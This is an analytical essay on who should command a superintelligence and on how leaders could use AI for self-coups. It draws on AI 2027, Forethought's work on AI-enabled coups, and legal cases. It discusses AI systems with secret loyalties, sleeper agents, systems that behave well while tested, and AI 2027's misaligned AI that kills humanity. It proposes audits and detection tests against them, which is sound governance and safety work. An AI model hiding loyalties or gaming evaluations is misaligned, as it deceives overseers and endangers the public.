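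*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and the AI gains so much influence over the government that nobody is likely to shut it down. It later kills everyone with a biological weapon. Dividing command doesn't help in this ending, because the AI was never obedient. In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and researchers build a superintelligence that follows orders. If two members had switched sides, the vote would have gone the other way. The people deciding also stood to lose a lot of power by slowing down, according to the paper's summary.

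The committee in the second ending grows to between 10 and 20 people, about half technology executives and half officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the standing instructions. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the machine, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against a colleague. As an election approaches, the members realise that the machine could be the best campaign adviser available. They give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise alert the public. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the machine. The vice-president, who responds that Congress would be too slow, wins the election.

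The committee's members have some of the motives Madison relied on, since they distrust one another. But no court or legislature shares in its command, and voters know little about it. The committee uses its power fairly well, although a different group might not have. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who based the story partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, label this happier ending a "Committee Takeover" in their summary and say that it is not a recommendation.

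### A worked allocation

A fuller division would give each of the six powers of command a main holder, and give someone else a way to resist.

| Power | Main holder | Who can resist, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standing instructions | The legislature, by public statute | The courts can strike down an unconstitutional instruction |
| Giving operational orders | The president or prime minister | The machine refuses orders that break the statute, and a court can suspend others |
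| Deciding access | A ministry | The statute guarantees access for legislators of every major party |
| Changing the system | A technical agency | No change takes effect until an independent auditor has checked it |
| Shutting down | The legislature, executive, courts or auditor, each acting alone | A long shutdown needs the legislature's approval |
| Appointing people | The executive, with the legislature's consent | Neither can dismiss the auditor alone |

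The auditor would also read every order and would report to the legislature. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose something similar for American government AI, with a public process for changing a model's rules and an audit whenever someone removes a safeguard. They want to reassure foreign rivals that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them, and a domestic opposition would want much the same reassurance.

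Suppose a president learns that a rival state is weeks away from having its own superintelligence, and he orders his country's superintelligence to sabotage the cooling system of the rival's data centre. Its standing instructions forbid attacks on other countries without the legislature's approval, unless the other country has attacked first, but the president's lawyers say that breaking a cooling system isn't an attack.

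Such arguments have worked before. In 2011 the American government argued that its air strikes in Libya weren't the kind of "hostilities" that must end after 60 days without congressional approval. Patell and Guest point out that tighter laws could have gaps too. For example, a 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI could carry out the sabotage in minutes without using soldiers.

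The machine therefore needs a rule for unclear orders. Forethought considers three. If the machine follows what the people who wrote its instructions privately meant, those people gain too much power. If it always defers to a committee of interpreters, the committee could use the machine to stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone might exploit an unforeseen loophole. A cautious compromise is for the machine to wait while a judge decides.

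So the machine suspends the order and alerts the auditor and a judge on night duty. The auditor informs legislators from both parties. In the United States that step would need protection, because the defence secretary can limit knowledge of the most secret weapons programmes to the leaders of a few committees and a couple of their staff. Patell and Guest propose ending this practice for weapons derived from AI. The judge hears from the lawyers at two in the morning and rules at six that sabotage is an attack. The president can then ask the legislature for approval or give up the plan.

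If the judge had ruled for the president, the operation would have begun, but any of the other bodies could still have stopped it. The auditor, for example, might have stopped it after discovering that the same cooling system served a hospital. Such a stop should cover only the disputed operation and expire after a few days unless the legislature extends it. Otherwise, one alarmed official could switch off a machine that the whole country relies on.

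Giving several bodies the power to stop an order blocks more improper orders, but also more proper ones. Suppose the legislature, the courts and the auditor would each stop half of all improper orders, and their mistakes were unrelated. One improper order in eight would get past all three. But if each also wrongly stopped 5% of proper orders, together they would block about 14%. That deadlock could do serious harm in a race to develop superintelligence, though it would do less in a slower race. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

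The United States couldn't adopt the whole allocation without amending its constitution. After *Chadha* and *Slaughter*, Congress might be unable to stop an operation without passing a new law, and an auditor who answered to Congress might also be unable to stop one. The power to stop the president would then belong mainly to the courts, but American judges have usually declined to settle disputes between presidents and legislators over war. A parliamentary state could adopt the whole allocation by statute, but a later statute could repeal it just as easily.

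### When one party controls every branch

Madison expected politicians to defend their own branch. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that most care more about their party. When different parties control the presidency and Congress, the branches compete much as Madison hoped. When one party controls both, legislators have little reason to resist a president whose success helps them win re-election.

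In the sabotage case, a legislature run by the president's party might approve the order within the hour or quietly change the standing instructions. It could also have confirmed a friendly auditor. If all three bodies always acted together, there would be one chance to catch an improper order instead of three, and half of those orders would get through instead of one in eight.

In the United States, the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress have belonged to different parties for roughly two-thirds of the time since 1969. But a usurper could wait until one party held the presidency and both chambers, and a superintelligence could do lasting damage in a single such period.

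Levinson and Pildes suggest giving powers directly to the opposition party. Germany already does this to some extent, since a quarter of its members of parliament can force an inquiry. In Britain, an opposition member chairs the parliamentary committee that examines public spending. A state could likewise let a quarter of its legislators suspend an operation for a day, or let the opposition choose the auditor. Such powers are a better safeguard than limiting how many members of a board come from one party, because a president can look for members of the other party who agree with him. The opposition could also use them to obstruct a government it merely dislikes, so the suspension would have to be short.

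Party loyalty also has limits. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt tried to add up to six judges to the Supreme Court, and the Senate blocked the plan even though his party held more than three-quarters of the seats. Defenders of divided command can fairly say that some legislators will resist their own president if the threat is obvious enough. Legislators would be less likely to resist the sabotage order, because it would be secret and might be popular.

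### When one body operates the machine

The allocation could also fail while every law remained in force. If the technical agency alone had the engineers, the data centre and the passwords, a judge's ruling would take effect only if the agency's staff entered it. The auditor would see only the logs the agency chose to hand over. An agency head who sided with the president could leave the other branches with no power except to object.

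A large technical lead would make this worse, because outsiders might not know enough to find a hidden loyalty in the project's systems. Forethought warns that the project's own audit would be unreliable too, since the AI systems doing the audit might share that loyalty.

Defenders reply that a state can divide technical control of the AI as well as the legal powers. Different teams could control different stages of training. Engineers could compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The courts and the legislature could each keep a copy and use it to check whether someone had tampered with the model, although it wouldn't reveal a loyalty planted before the fingerprint was computed. Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

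Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centre from outside networks to protect it from hackers, so the president could not have a remote switch and would have to send an order to a designated person on the site. A judge would have to do the same, so each branch would need its own person in the building who could stop the machine by hand. The strongest practical objection to dividing the machinery is that more people and more copies would give spies more targets.

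### When the members collude

The people who share command might also collude. The open logs in *AI 2027* protect the committee's members from each other, but they don't protect the public if all the members join the same plot. Hamilton feared this kind of collusion in small councils. A superintelligence would make an agreement easier to reach, because it could offer every member a lot and find terms that suited them all.

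Today such a bargain would need many outsiders to cooperate. Forethought gives the example of a supreme court that baselessly claims the powers of the other two branches. Soldiers would be unlikely to support the court despite its formal right to interpret the law, but a machine trained to always accept the court's interpretation would obey.

One remedy is to bring in people who would lose from the bargain, such as opposition legislators and allied governments. Madison's remedy was a second layer of government. He thought the American states and the federal government would control each other, while each was also divided within itself. A few state governors, some from each party, could hold keys that the machine needed every month. A plot would then have to include politicians who had separate voters and little to gain from a stronger national government. The machine could also be made to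 refuse certain orders, such as an order to cancel an election, even if everyone who shares command approves them.

All of these safeguards depend on people who could later try to remove them. Forethought thinks many would survive, because a leader who took away another body's veto or access would provoke powerful people to resist. It also expects that many would-be usurpers would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling obstacles. As long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even ambitious leaders have a reason to support limits on that person. That reason will weaken as a project nears completion and its likely commander becomes obvious.

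## Whether a chief executive could use the machine to stay in power unlawfully

In most states the chief executive is the most likely commander of a superintelligence. Supporters and opponents of that choice disagree first about whether anyone could still remove him. Hamilton thought an executive was safe in a republic only if it answered to the people. A president who can lose an election or face impeachment answers to someone. If he could use the machine to stay in office anyway, his electoral mandate would no longer be a reason to give him command, and there would be little point in having one person to blame.

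### Self-coups, military coups and backsliding

A self-coup is an unlawful seizure of further power by a leader who already holds office, usually by closing or disabling the legislature or courts. An ordinary coup is directed against the leader, and *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers are usually in charge. A general can use his own troops, but a president has to persuade troops under other people's command to enforce an order that nobody is legally bound to obey. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) therefore treats the army as the accomplice a president needs most.

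Backsliding is slower and mostly lawful. A leader fills the courts with loyalists, changes the election rules and extends his own term, with the legislature's approval at each step. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades and an authoritarian state by 2020, but it's hard to say exactly when it changed. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, uses this example in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview. He calls this process an "executive coup" and treats the term as another name for a self-coup. Most political scientists distinguish backsliding from self-coups, so their figures on self-coups cover only part of what Forethought fears.

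### How often self-coups succeed

The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. A third of the attempts took place in the last ten years of the period.

Other counts of self-coups differ widely. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists coups of every kind but publishes no separate total for self-coups. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found 31 in an earlier version of its list, only nine of them in democracies. Arthur Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets and found 147, plus 90 doubtful cases. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a count of 106 by Zhu.

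| Count | Period | What it covers | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | 1945 to 2024 | Self-coups by elected leaders | 46 | More than four in five |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 1951 to 2021 | Self-coups in democracies | 9 | 4 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 1951 to 2021 | Self-coups in dictatorships | 21 | 18 |
| Zhu, in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* | 1945 to 2020 | Self-coups in all countries | 106 | 86 |
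| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | Coups of every kind, leaving out 281 conspiracies | 880 | 472 |

The gap between four in nine and more than four in five matters because democracies usually survive an attempt at the first rate but not at the second. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count only coercive moves against another branch of government, while Chin and Wright also include illegal interference with elections. Nine cases are also too few for a reliable percentage. Leaders tend to try only when they think their chances are good, so the high success rates don't mean that any president who tried would probably succeed. A machine that improved those chances might lead to more attempts without changing the success rate.

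The two groups do agree on why self-coups fail. Chin and Wright find that most failures happen when military and party leaders defect. Among the nine democratic cases, every leader who succeeded in closing another branch had the army's support, and all but one of those who failed lacked it. The exception was El Salvador in 2020, where the president had the army's support but backed down when the Supreme Court ruled against him.

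### Peru in 1992 and 2022

The same manoeuvre has both succeeded and failed in Peru. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori, whose party held few seats in Congress, demanded extraordinary powers to fight terrorism. Congress resisted, so he announced he was dissolving it. The army surrounded the building with tanks and kept the legislators out, and a more obedient legislature later replaced them. Most Peruvians supported him, partly because earlier governments had failed to defeat the Shining Path guerrillas, according to TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*. He won re-election in 1995 and stayed in power until 2000.

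On 7 December 2022 President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, hours before it was due to vote on his removal. The armed forces and police refused in a joint statement to support him, and several ministers resigned. With no tanks outside to stop it, Congress met and removed him the same afternoon, and police detained him as he tried to reach the Mexican embassy.

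Peruvian presidents Alberto Fujimori, in 1992, and Pedro Castillo, in 2022, gave much the same order to dissolve Congress. The army cooperated with Fujimori but refused to support Castillo, and its choice decided the result both times. Fujimori's popularity probably made it easier for the generals to help him, but the legislators couldn't get past the tanks whatever the public thought.

### South Korea in December 2024

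On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, citing a threat from "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". His real difficulty was an opposition majority in the National Assembly. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* describes how the decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

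Soldiers and police blockaded the Assembly, but lawmakers broke through. Just after 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon said at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. The constitution requires a majority of all 300 members to end martial law, so the vote would have failed if the blockade had kept out 40 of those who voted.

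The soldiers had the weapons to do that, but they hesitated to use force. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) reports one explanation from the political scientist Kang Won-taek, that they remembered May 1980, when the army killed protesters in the city of Gwangju. But 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) describes the military as divided, with some parts supporting Yoon and others undermining him, and emphasises that the Assembly met before anyone could stop it. The outcome therefore depended on both the soldiers' hesitation and the legislators' speed.

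The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and he has appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. Yoon had denied his cabinet a proper chance to deliberate, falsified the official proclamation, and used the presidential security service to resist arrest.

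On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced former South Korean president Yoon's prison sentence for a drone operation from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that, before he decreed martial law, he had drones sent into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify it. The judges found that he believed he could use his authority as commander-in-chief "for political gains".

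The drone operation worked better than the blockade, at least as a military task, because it needed far fewer people. A small unit could fly the drones, and an order to send them into enemy territory resembled an ordinary mission. Soldiers sent to close the Assembly had to confront their own legislators in front of cameras.

Robots controlled by an obedient machine would not have been restrained by the memory of Gwangju, and could have closed every entrance to the Assembly before the members arrived. But the speaker could still have called on the public to come, and the other parties could still have refused to recognise the decree. How much this resistance would have mattered depends on what else the machine could do, which is the subject of Forethought's argument.

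### The argument that AI could replace a leader's accomplices

In outline, Forethought argues as follows:

1. To seize power, a leader needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.
2. Advanced AI will be able to do those people's work, including the work of soldiers.
3. A leader could make that AI loyal to himself, or get the use of abilities that nobody else has.
4. He could then seize power with very few human supporters, or with none.

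An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law and institutions. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because people will demand that government systems follow the law. But leaders ordinarily want loyal staff, even before they consider a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch with only minimal checks on whether his orders are legal. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the courts allow it under pressure from the president.

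A secret loyalty is harder to notice, because the system appears to serve the army or ministry that uses it while working for someone else. Researchers have already built small demonstrations, known as sleeper agents, that hide their aims until a chosen moment. Forethought says that present versions are basic and easy to discover, and that making one takes so much technical work that colleagues would notice. But once AI does the research, there may be no colleagues to notice. The head of an AI project is the person most likely to plant a secret loyalty, so a president would probably need that person's help.

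In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that a secretly loyal minority of military machines might be enough for a coup. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting one another and end up on the winning side. Plotters mainly need to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they seize radio stations. If 10% of a country's military machines were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotter would win.

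Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and political strategy. A head of state could demand them for himself on grounds of national security. He would not need any robots at first, as Forethought's scenario of an executive coup shows:

- A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for his own use.
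- They help his party win landslide elections through finely tuned messages and targeted influence campaigns.
- He uses them to watch the population and to bring selective lawsuits against his opponents.
- He secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
- By then he has so much influence over public opinion, and faces so few effective checks, that he dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition.

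Yoon's drone operation resembles the fourth step, which makes the story less far-fetched. But Yoon needed soldiers and security officials to carry out his plan, and courts later convicted several of them.

Davidson has changed the emphasis of this argument but not its conclusion. The April 2025 study dealt mostly with coups that use military AI. By August he was saying that mature democracies are fairly safe from military coups but much less safe from executive coups, which AI makes "a fair bit more plausible". A summary of another interview with him, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), lists three separate threats: subverting the existing army, building a private one, and using AI to dismantle checks and balances after winning office.

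### Whether armies would hand force to machines

The second and third steps of the argument assume that a state would let machines use force without soldiers. Officers have good reason to object, since the machines would take over their work and influence. The Pentagon has denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement. A legislature would also have to pay for such a force, and factories would take time to build it, so the public would probably have some warning.

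Forethought accepts that armies will be cautious but expects military competition to erode that caution. If AI can do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, an army that insists on human crews may expect to lose. A warning that robots might be used in a coup will sound speculative next to a general's warning about losing a war. This is plausible, and there is a precedent, since civilians began to lose custody of the atomic bomb to the military during the Korean War.

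A usurper doesn't need the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions whose leaders kept everyone else from intervening. In Yoon's attempt in Seoul, the target was one building. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the army never agrees to obey the president in a dispute with the legislature, so he uses superior hacking tools to disable some of its robots and take over the rest. A president might also misuse the procurement system to build a personal guard. Even a small force can matter, as it did when Yoon used his security service to resist arrest.

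Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on the country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to put down any uprising, and they could refuse, as they did in South Korea. The rule would still allow the weapons to fight foreign invaders at home, and a leader might try to label protesters as invaders. Yoon had already linked his opponents to North Korea. Robots could also block a door without firing, so a useful rule would have to cover blockades and arrests too.

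### Whether a law-following machine would refuse

Forethought's first proposed safeguard is to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. In some ways this would be a better barrier than human conscience, because nobody could bribe or frighten such a machine, and it would have no livelihood to lose.

Using the machine in place of officers would also replace many separate decisions with one. Suppose that carrying out an order takes 20 officers and that each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If 20 copies of one model carry out the order instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse. The people who train the model therefore decide in advance whether it will obey, whereas the officers would each have decided when they received the order.

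The South Korean case shows how hard the training would be. A law-following machine should have refused to blockade the Assembly. The constitution lets martial law restrict the press and the courts but doesn't mention the legislature, which a machine could easily have checked. The drone operation would have been much harder to judge. Commanders-in-chief may lawfully order secret missions, and this one was criminal largely because of its purpose, which Yoon had reason to hide. Even with the evidence, two courts disagreed about what "benefiting the enemy" means. The appeals judges held that the crime requires actual damage to the country's military interests. A machine would have had to decide beforehand, perhaps knowing only the drones' route.

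A leader could also use his own AI system to draft legal arguments to persuade the law-following one, as Forethought warns military leaders could do. Some of the most dangerous preparations may not be illegal. Forethought gives the example of planting a secret loyalty, which it wants developers to prohibit separately. But a machine that refused every order of doubtful legality would be much less useful in a war, and its commander would have a defensible reason to remove the rule requiring it to refuse.

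It also matters whether the machine stands aside or intervenes. Hesitation by the soldiers in Seoul helped the legislators because Yoon needed them to act, but in Davidson's 10% scenario, hesitation by the law-following majority would help the usurper. However, a machine that acts against any president it classifies as a lawbreaker could overthrow an innocent one. Forethought more modestly proposes that AI systems alert several independent bodies when anyone asks for help with a coup. That would have helped in South Korea, where the Assembly had only a few hours to respond.

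All of this depends on who trains the machine. Davidson thinks it might be "completely legal" under current American law to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. If the executive branch runs the training, the president can have the law-following rule weakened, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government will fight to remove a supplier's limits. Forethought replies that governments can't change a supplier's contract terms on their own, and that independent teams should test every system and audit it for hidden loyalties. Those safeguards are much stronger when private companies build the machine than when the state does. In a state project, they would need a legislature or court that could stop the training, and a president planning a self-coup would want to remove that power first.

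### Whether other states or companies could resist

Foreign governments have sometimes reversed a power grab. In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election and refused to leave office. A group of West African states moved troops against him the next month, and he left the country. Sanctions and a refusal to recognise the new government can also help. But Chin and Wright think democracies have become less willing to punish coup leaders, and they suspect this is one reason self-coups have become more common.

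The Gambia is small, and its neighbours had stronger armies. If the chief executive of the leading AI power carried out a self-coup, other countries would have the weaker armies, and Forethought fears that he could then dominate them as well. Nuclear-armed states might still deter him from attacking them, but they could do little to protect the courts and legislature in his own country.

Companies with systems almost as good as the government's would have a better chance. They could find planted loyalties, patch the weaknesses a hacker would use, and tell the public when a leader lied about a supposed foreign attack. Forethought agrees that if everyone had these abilities, groups could keep one another in check. But it expects the number of leading projects to shrink, because training costs are rising and the first project to automate its own research could pull far ahead. The government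 could also merge the projects or order companies to hand over their models. The American order of June 2026 got a model switched off for every customer without a merger.

A 2026 post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has already reduced the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. It also describes Glasswing, the company's programme for strengthening the defences of critical organisations before a more general release, as a useful precedent. Such access would help against a self-coup if it included the legislature, the courts and the opposition parties. If it went mainly to the executive, it would strengthen the branch that most needed watching.

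Companies can therefore credibly resist only while several of them remain close to the lead in AI development. The argument that a self-coup is unlikely to succeed is weakest when one government project is years ahead of everyone else, which is the situation many supporters of a state project want.

### Whether a leader who can win elections would need a coup

If the machine is persuasive enough to win elections, a president may have no reason to try something as risky as surrounding the legislature. About 40% of the self-coup attempts that Chin and Wright recorded in democracies aimed to undermine an election or keep the winner out of office. A leader who expected to win fairly would not have that motive.

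A chief executive who can win elections may still have a motive to hold power unlawfully. An American president can't stand for a third term, however popular he is. More than half of the self-coup attempts targeted a legislature or a court, and Fujimori closed Congress with the support of most of the public. With a persuasive machine, though, he might have won a majority in Congress instead of using tanks to close it.

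Nayib Bukele, the Salvadoran president, found such a route without a superintelligence. In 2020 he marched into the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan, then backed down. He gained much more from the next year's election, in which his party won a large majority. The new legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional court, and their replacements allowed him to stand for a second consecutive term, which earlier judges had ruled out. He won easily in 2024.

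A president who stays in power through lawful steps is a serious problem for law-following AI. A machine that refuses illegal orders would still help him win a majority, draft the laws that his majority passed, and enforce them. If each step were lawful, the machine would never refuse. Forethought proposes forbidding government AI to serve partisan interests and giving other parties the same help with strategy. The ban on partisan use is hard to apply, because a president's policies are supposed to win votes, and an honest account of a successful policy is also good campaign material. Giving the opposition the same help is more promising, since two equally good campaigns would at least give voters a choice.

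Nobody yet knows whether AI can persuade people well enough to guarantee landslide election wins, and Forethought says it is unclear how large an advantage it would have over human campaigners. Voters have fixed loyalties and hear from friends as well as politicians, and they may learn to distrust messages from machines. But a government funded by taxes on AI companies might also need voters' approval less. Forethought compares it to a state funded by oil, because a ruler with that income has less reason to care whether his citizens prosper.

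### What evidence could settle it

Historical data can't show whether a self-coup would work without human accomplices, because every leader who has tried one needed them. Some parts of Forethought's argument can still be tested.

Independent teams could give military and government AI systems hundreds of orders based on real self-coups, including the blockade in Seoul and the drone flights, sometimes hiding the purpose. Skilled lawyers could then argue with the systems that refused. If the systems still refused nearly all the unlawful orders and obeyed nearly all the lawful ones, a self-coup through openly loyal machines would look much less likely. If they obeyed many of the unlawful orders, that would support Forethought's argument.

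Researchers should test whether secret loyalties can be detected by having one team plant a loyalty in a model and another team try to find it without knowing what it is looking for. Above all, they should test whether the second team still succeeds when the first has better AI, as people planting a real loyalty would in a project with a long lead.

To see whether the conditions for a self-coup were developing, legislators could also require the armed forces to report how much force they could use at home without human soldiers, and who could order it, and track how many months the executive's best system was ahead of the best one available to the opposition. Researchers could measure how much AI campaigning changes actual votes over a whole campaign, when both sides use it and when only one does.

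A machine with a secret loyalty could detect a test and behave well until it ended, so Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data, the code and the record of who changed it, as well as the finished system. A president's refusal to allow this would also give the public some evidence of a secret loyalty.

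## Whether emergency powers would hand command to the executive

A president might be able to use emergency powers to take command of a superintelligence without a coup. Suppose a statute lets Congress write the standing instructions and leaves the operational orders to a board. In a grave enough crisis, the president could declare an emergency and take over the board's job until the crisis ended. Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt's *State of Emergency*. Anyone who wants to give command to someone other than the chief executive therefore has to show that the arrangement would survive a crisis, and some legal scholars doubt that any could.

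### Declaring an emergency in the United States

The American constitution says very little about emergencies, so presidents rely mostly on statutes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency by proclamation, and doesn't define what counts as one. The declaration only activates powers contained in more than a hundred other statutes, and the president has to name the ones he is using. Under one of these, the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a threat of war can close or take over facilities for wire communication, which might include the networks that serve a data centre.

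An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and he can renew it as often as he likes. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 continuing emergencies in October 2025. Congress can pass a resolution to end one, but the president can veto it. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall. Both chambers voted to end it, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds needed.

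The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers threats that come largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency, a president can use the act to freeze foreign-owned property and block dealings with foreigners. For example, he could stop an AI company from serving foreign customers. It would be much harder to use the act to make the company, or another part of his own government, follow his orders.

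Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act doesn't authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). It distinguished a power to "regulate" imports from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress (Paul Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). The Court based its decision on what the act allows, not on whether trade deficits are an emergency.

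The ruling also came more than ten months after Trump announced the broadest tariffs. By then the government had collected over $130 billion, and within hours of the ruling it imposed replacement tariffs under a different statute, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A president who lost one legal basis for commanding a superintelligence could likewise look for another, possibly with the superintelligence's help.

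### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the statute most likely to reach an AI company, and its main powers don't require a declared emergency. The president only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the Act authorizes an order depends on what the government demands.

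The Defense Production Act clearly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and the government regularly uses it to do so, including for software. The president may also make companies accept contracts and may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets. The government has barely used this power of allocation since the Korean War, so nobody knows its limits.

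A demand for a model without the company's contractual limits, such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, is harder to assess. The government could argue that it wants the same product on different terms, and the company could reply that the limits are part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

Forcing a company to retrain its model would be the hardest order to justify under the act, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and the act doesn't clearly let a president order one. The company could also argue that training a model is expression, which the government can't dictate. In 2016 a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the government had relied on a much vaguer law. Yet retraining is the power a president would most want, since whoever can retrain the system can change whom it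 obeys.

A threat to use the act may work even if no court tests it. Refusing an order under the act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and then sue. Officials threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026 before choosing other penalties. In November the *Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the act to press the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to bring back its chief executive. The Pentagon said these discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

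Most of these powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews the act, which it tends to do. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, and senators put an extension into that summer's stopgap spending bill. Congress may also create new powers. In July, members of both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The proposal would directly give the executive part of the command over such systems.

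### Inherent power and the steel mills

If the state owned the superintelligence, there would be no company to compel. A president who wanted to take command from a board would have to claim that the constitution already gave him the power to defend the country, regardless of the statute on command. Abraham Lincoln made such a claim in 1861, when he blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money without congressional authorisation.

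The leading case against such claims is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would cut off the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the most influential. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will.

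Jackson's test would favour a board that Congress had explicitly put in command. It would help the board much less if the statute contained a vague exception for emergencies, because the president could then claim to be acting with Congress's permission. The drafters would have to specify either that no emergency transfers command or exactly which emergencies do.

In 2023 The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that a president could use emergency and inherent powers to put government directors on the boards of AI companies. The article says *Youngstown* was different because steel did not threaten the state's existence and because the AI companies would stay in private hands. The second point is weak, since the steel companies also kept title to their mills. The article adds that a president could ignore the Supreme Court in a true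 emergency, as Lincoln ignored the chief justice's ruling on detention without trial, but a president who did so would have no legal limit left.

Truman obeyed the ruling and returned the mills the same day. But he had already held them for eight weeks, which did little lasting harm because a steel mill can do little besides make steel. Courts have deferred to presidents far more often than they have stopped them. Rozenshtein's examples include the decisions that upheld Lincoln's blockade and the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

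### Germany's state of defence

Under Germany's constitution, the defence minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, and command passes to the chancellor when a state of defence begins. Parliament normally has to approve the declaration, and a joint committee of both chambers can act if parliament can't meet. If an armed attack comes too suddenly for either to act, the constitution treats the state of defence as having begun when the attack did.

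Something similar could work for a superintelligence. An automatic transfer would be fast enough for an attack that lasted minutes, and parliament could still replace the chancellor. But someone would have to decide that an attack had begun, and a foreign system probing the power grid is harder to recognise than tanks crossing a border. *The Emergency Constitution*, by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004), praises the Germans for requiring parliament's approval. But it criticises them for letting an emergency continue until parliament votes to end it, which could let a chancellor with a loyal majority keep command indefinitely.

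A government with a parliamentary majority may not need to declare an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government issued so many presidential orders in 2018 and 2019 that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

### Whether emergencies erode democracy

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, so a country with a 4% chance of eroding in a normal year, for example, would have a 7% chance under a state of emergency.

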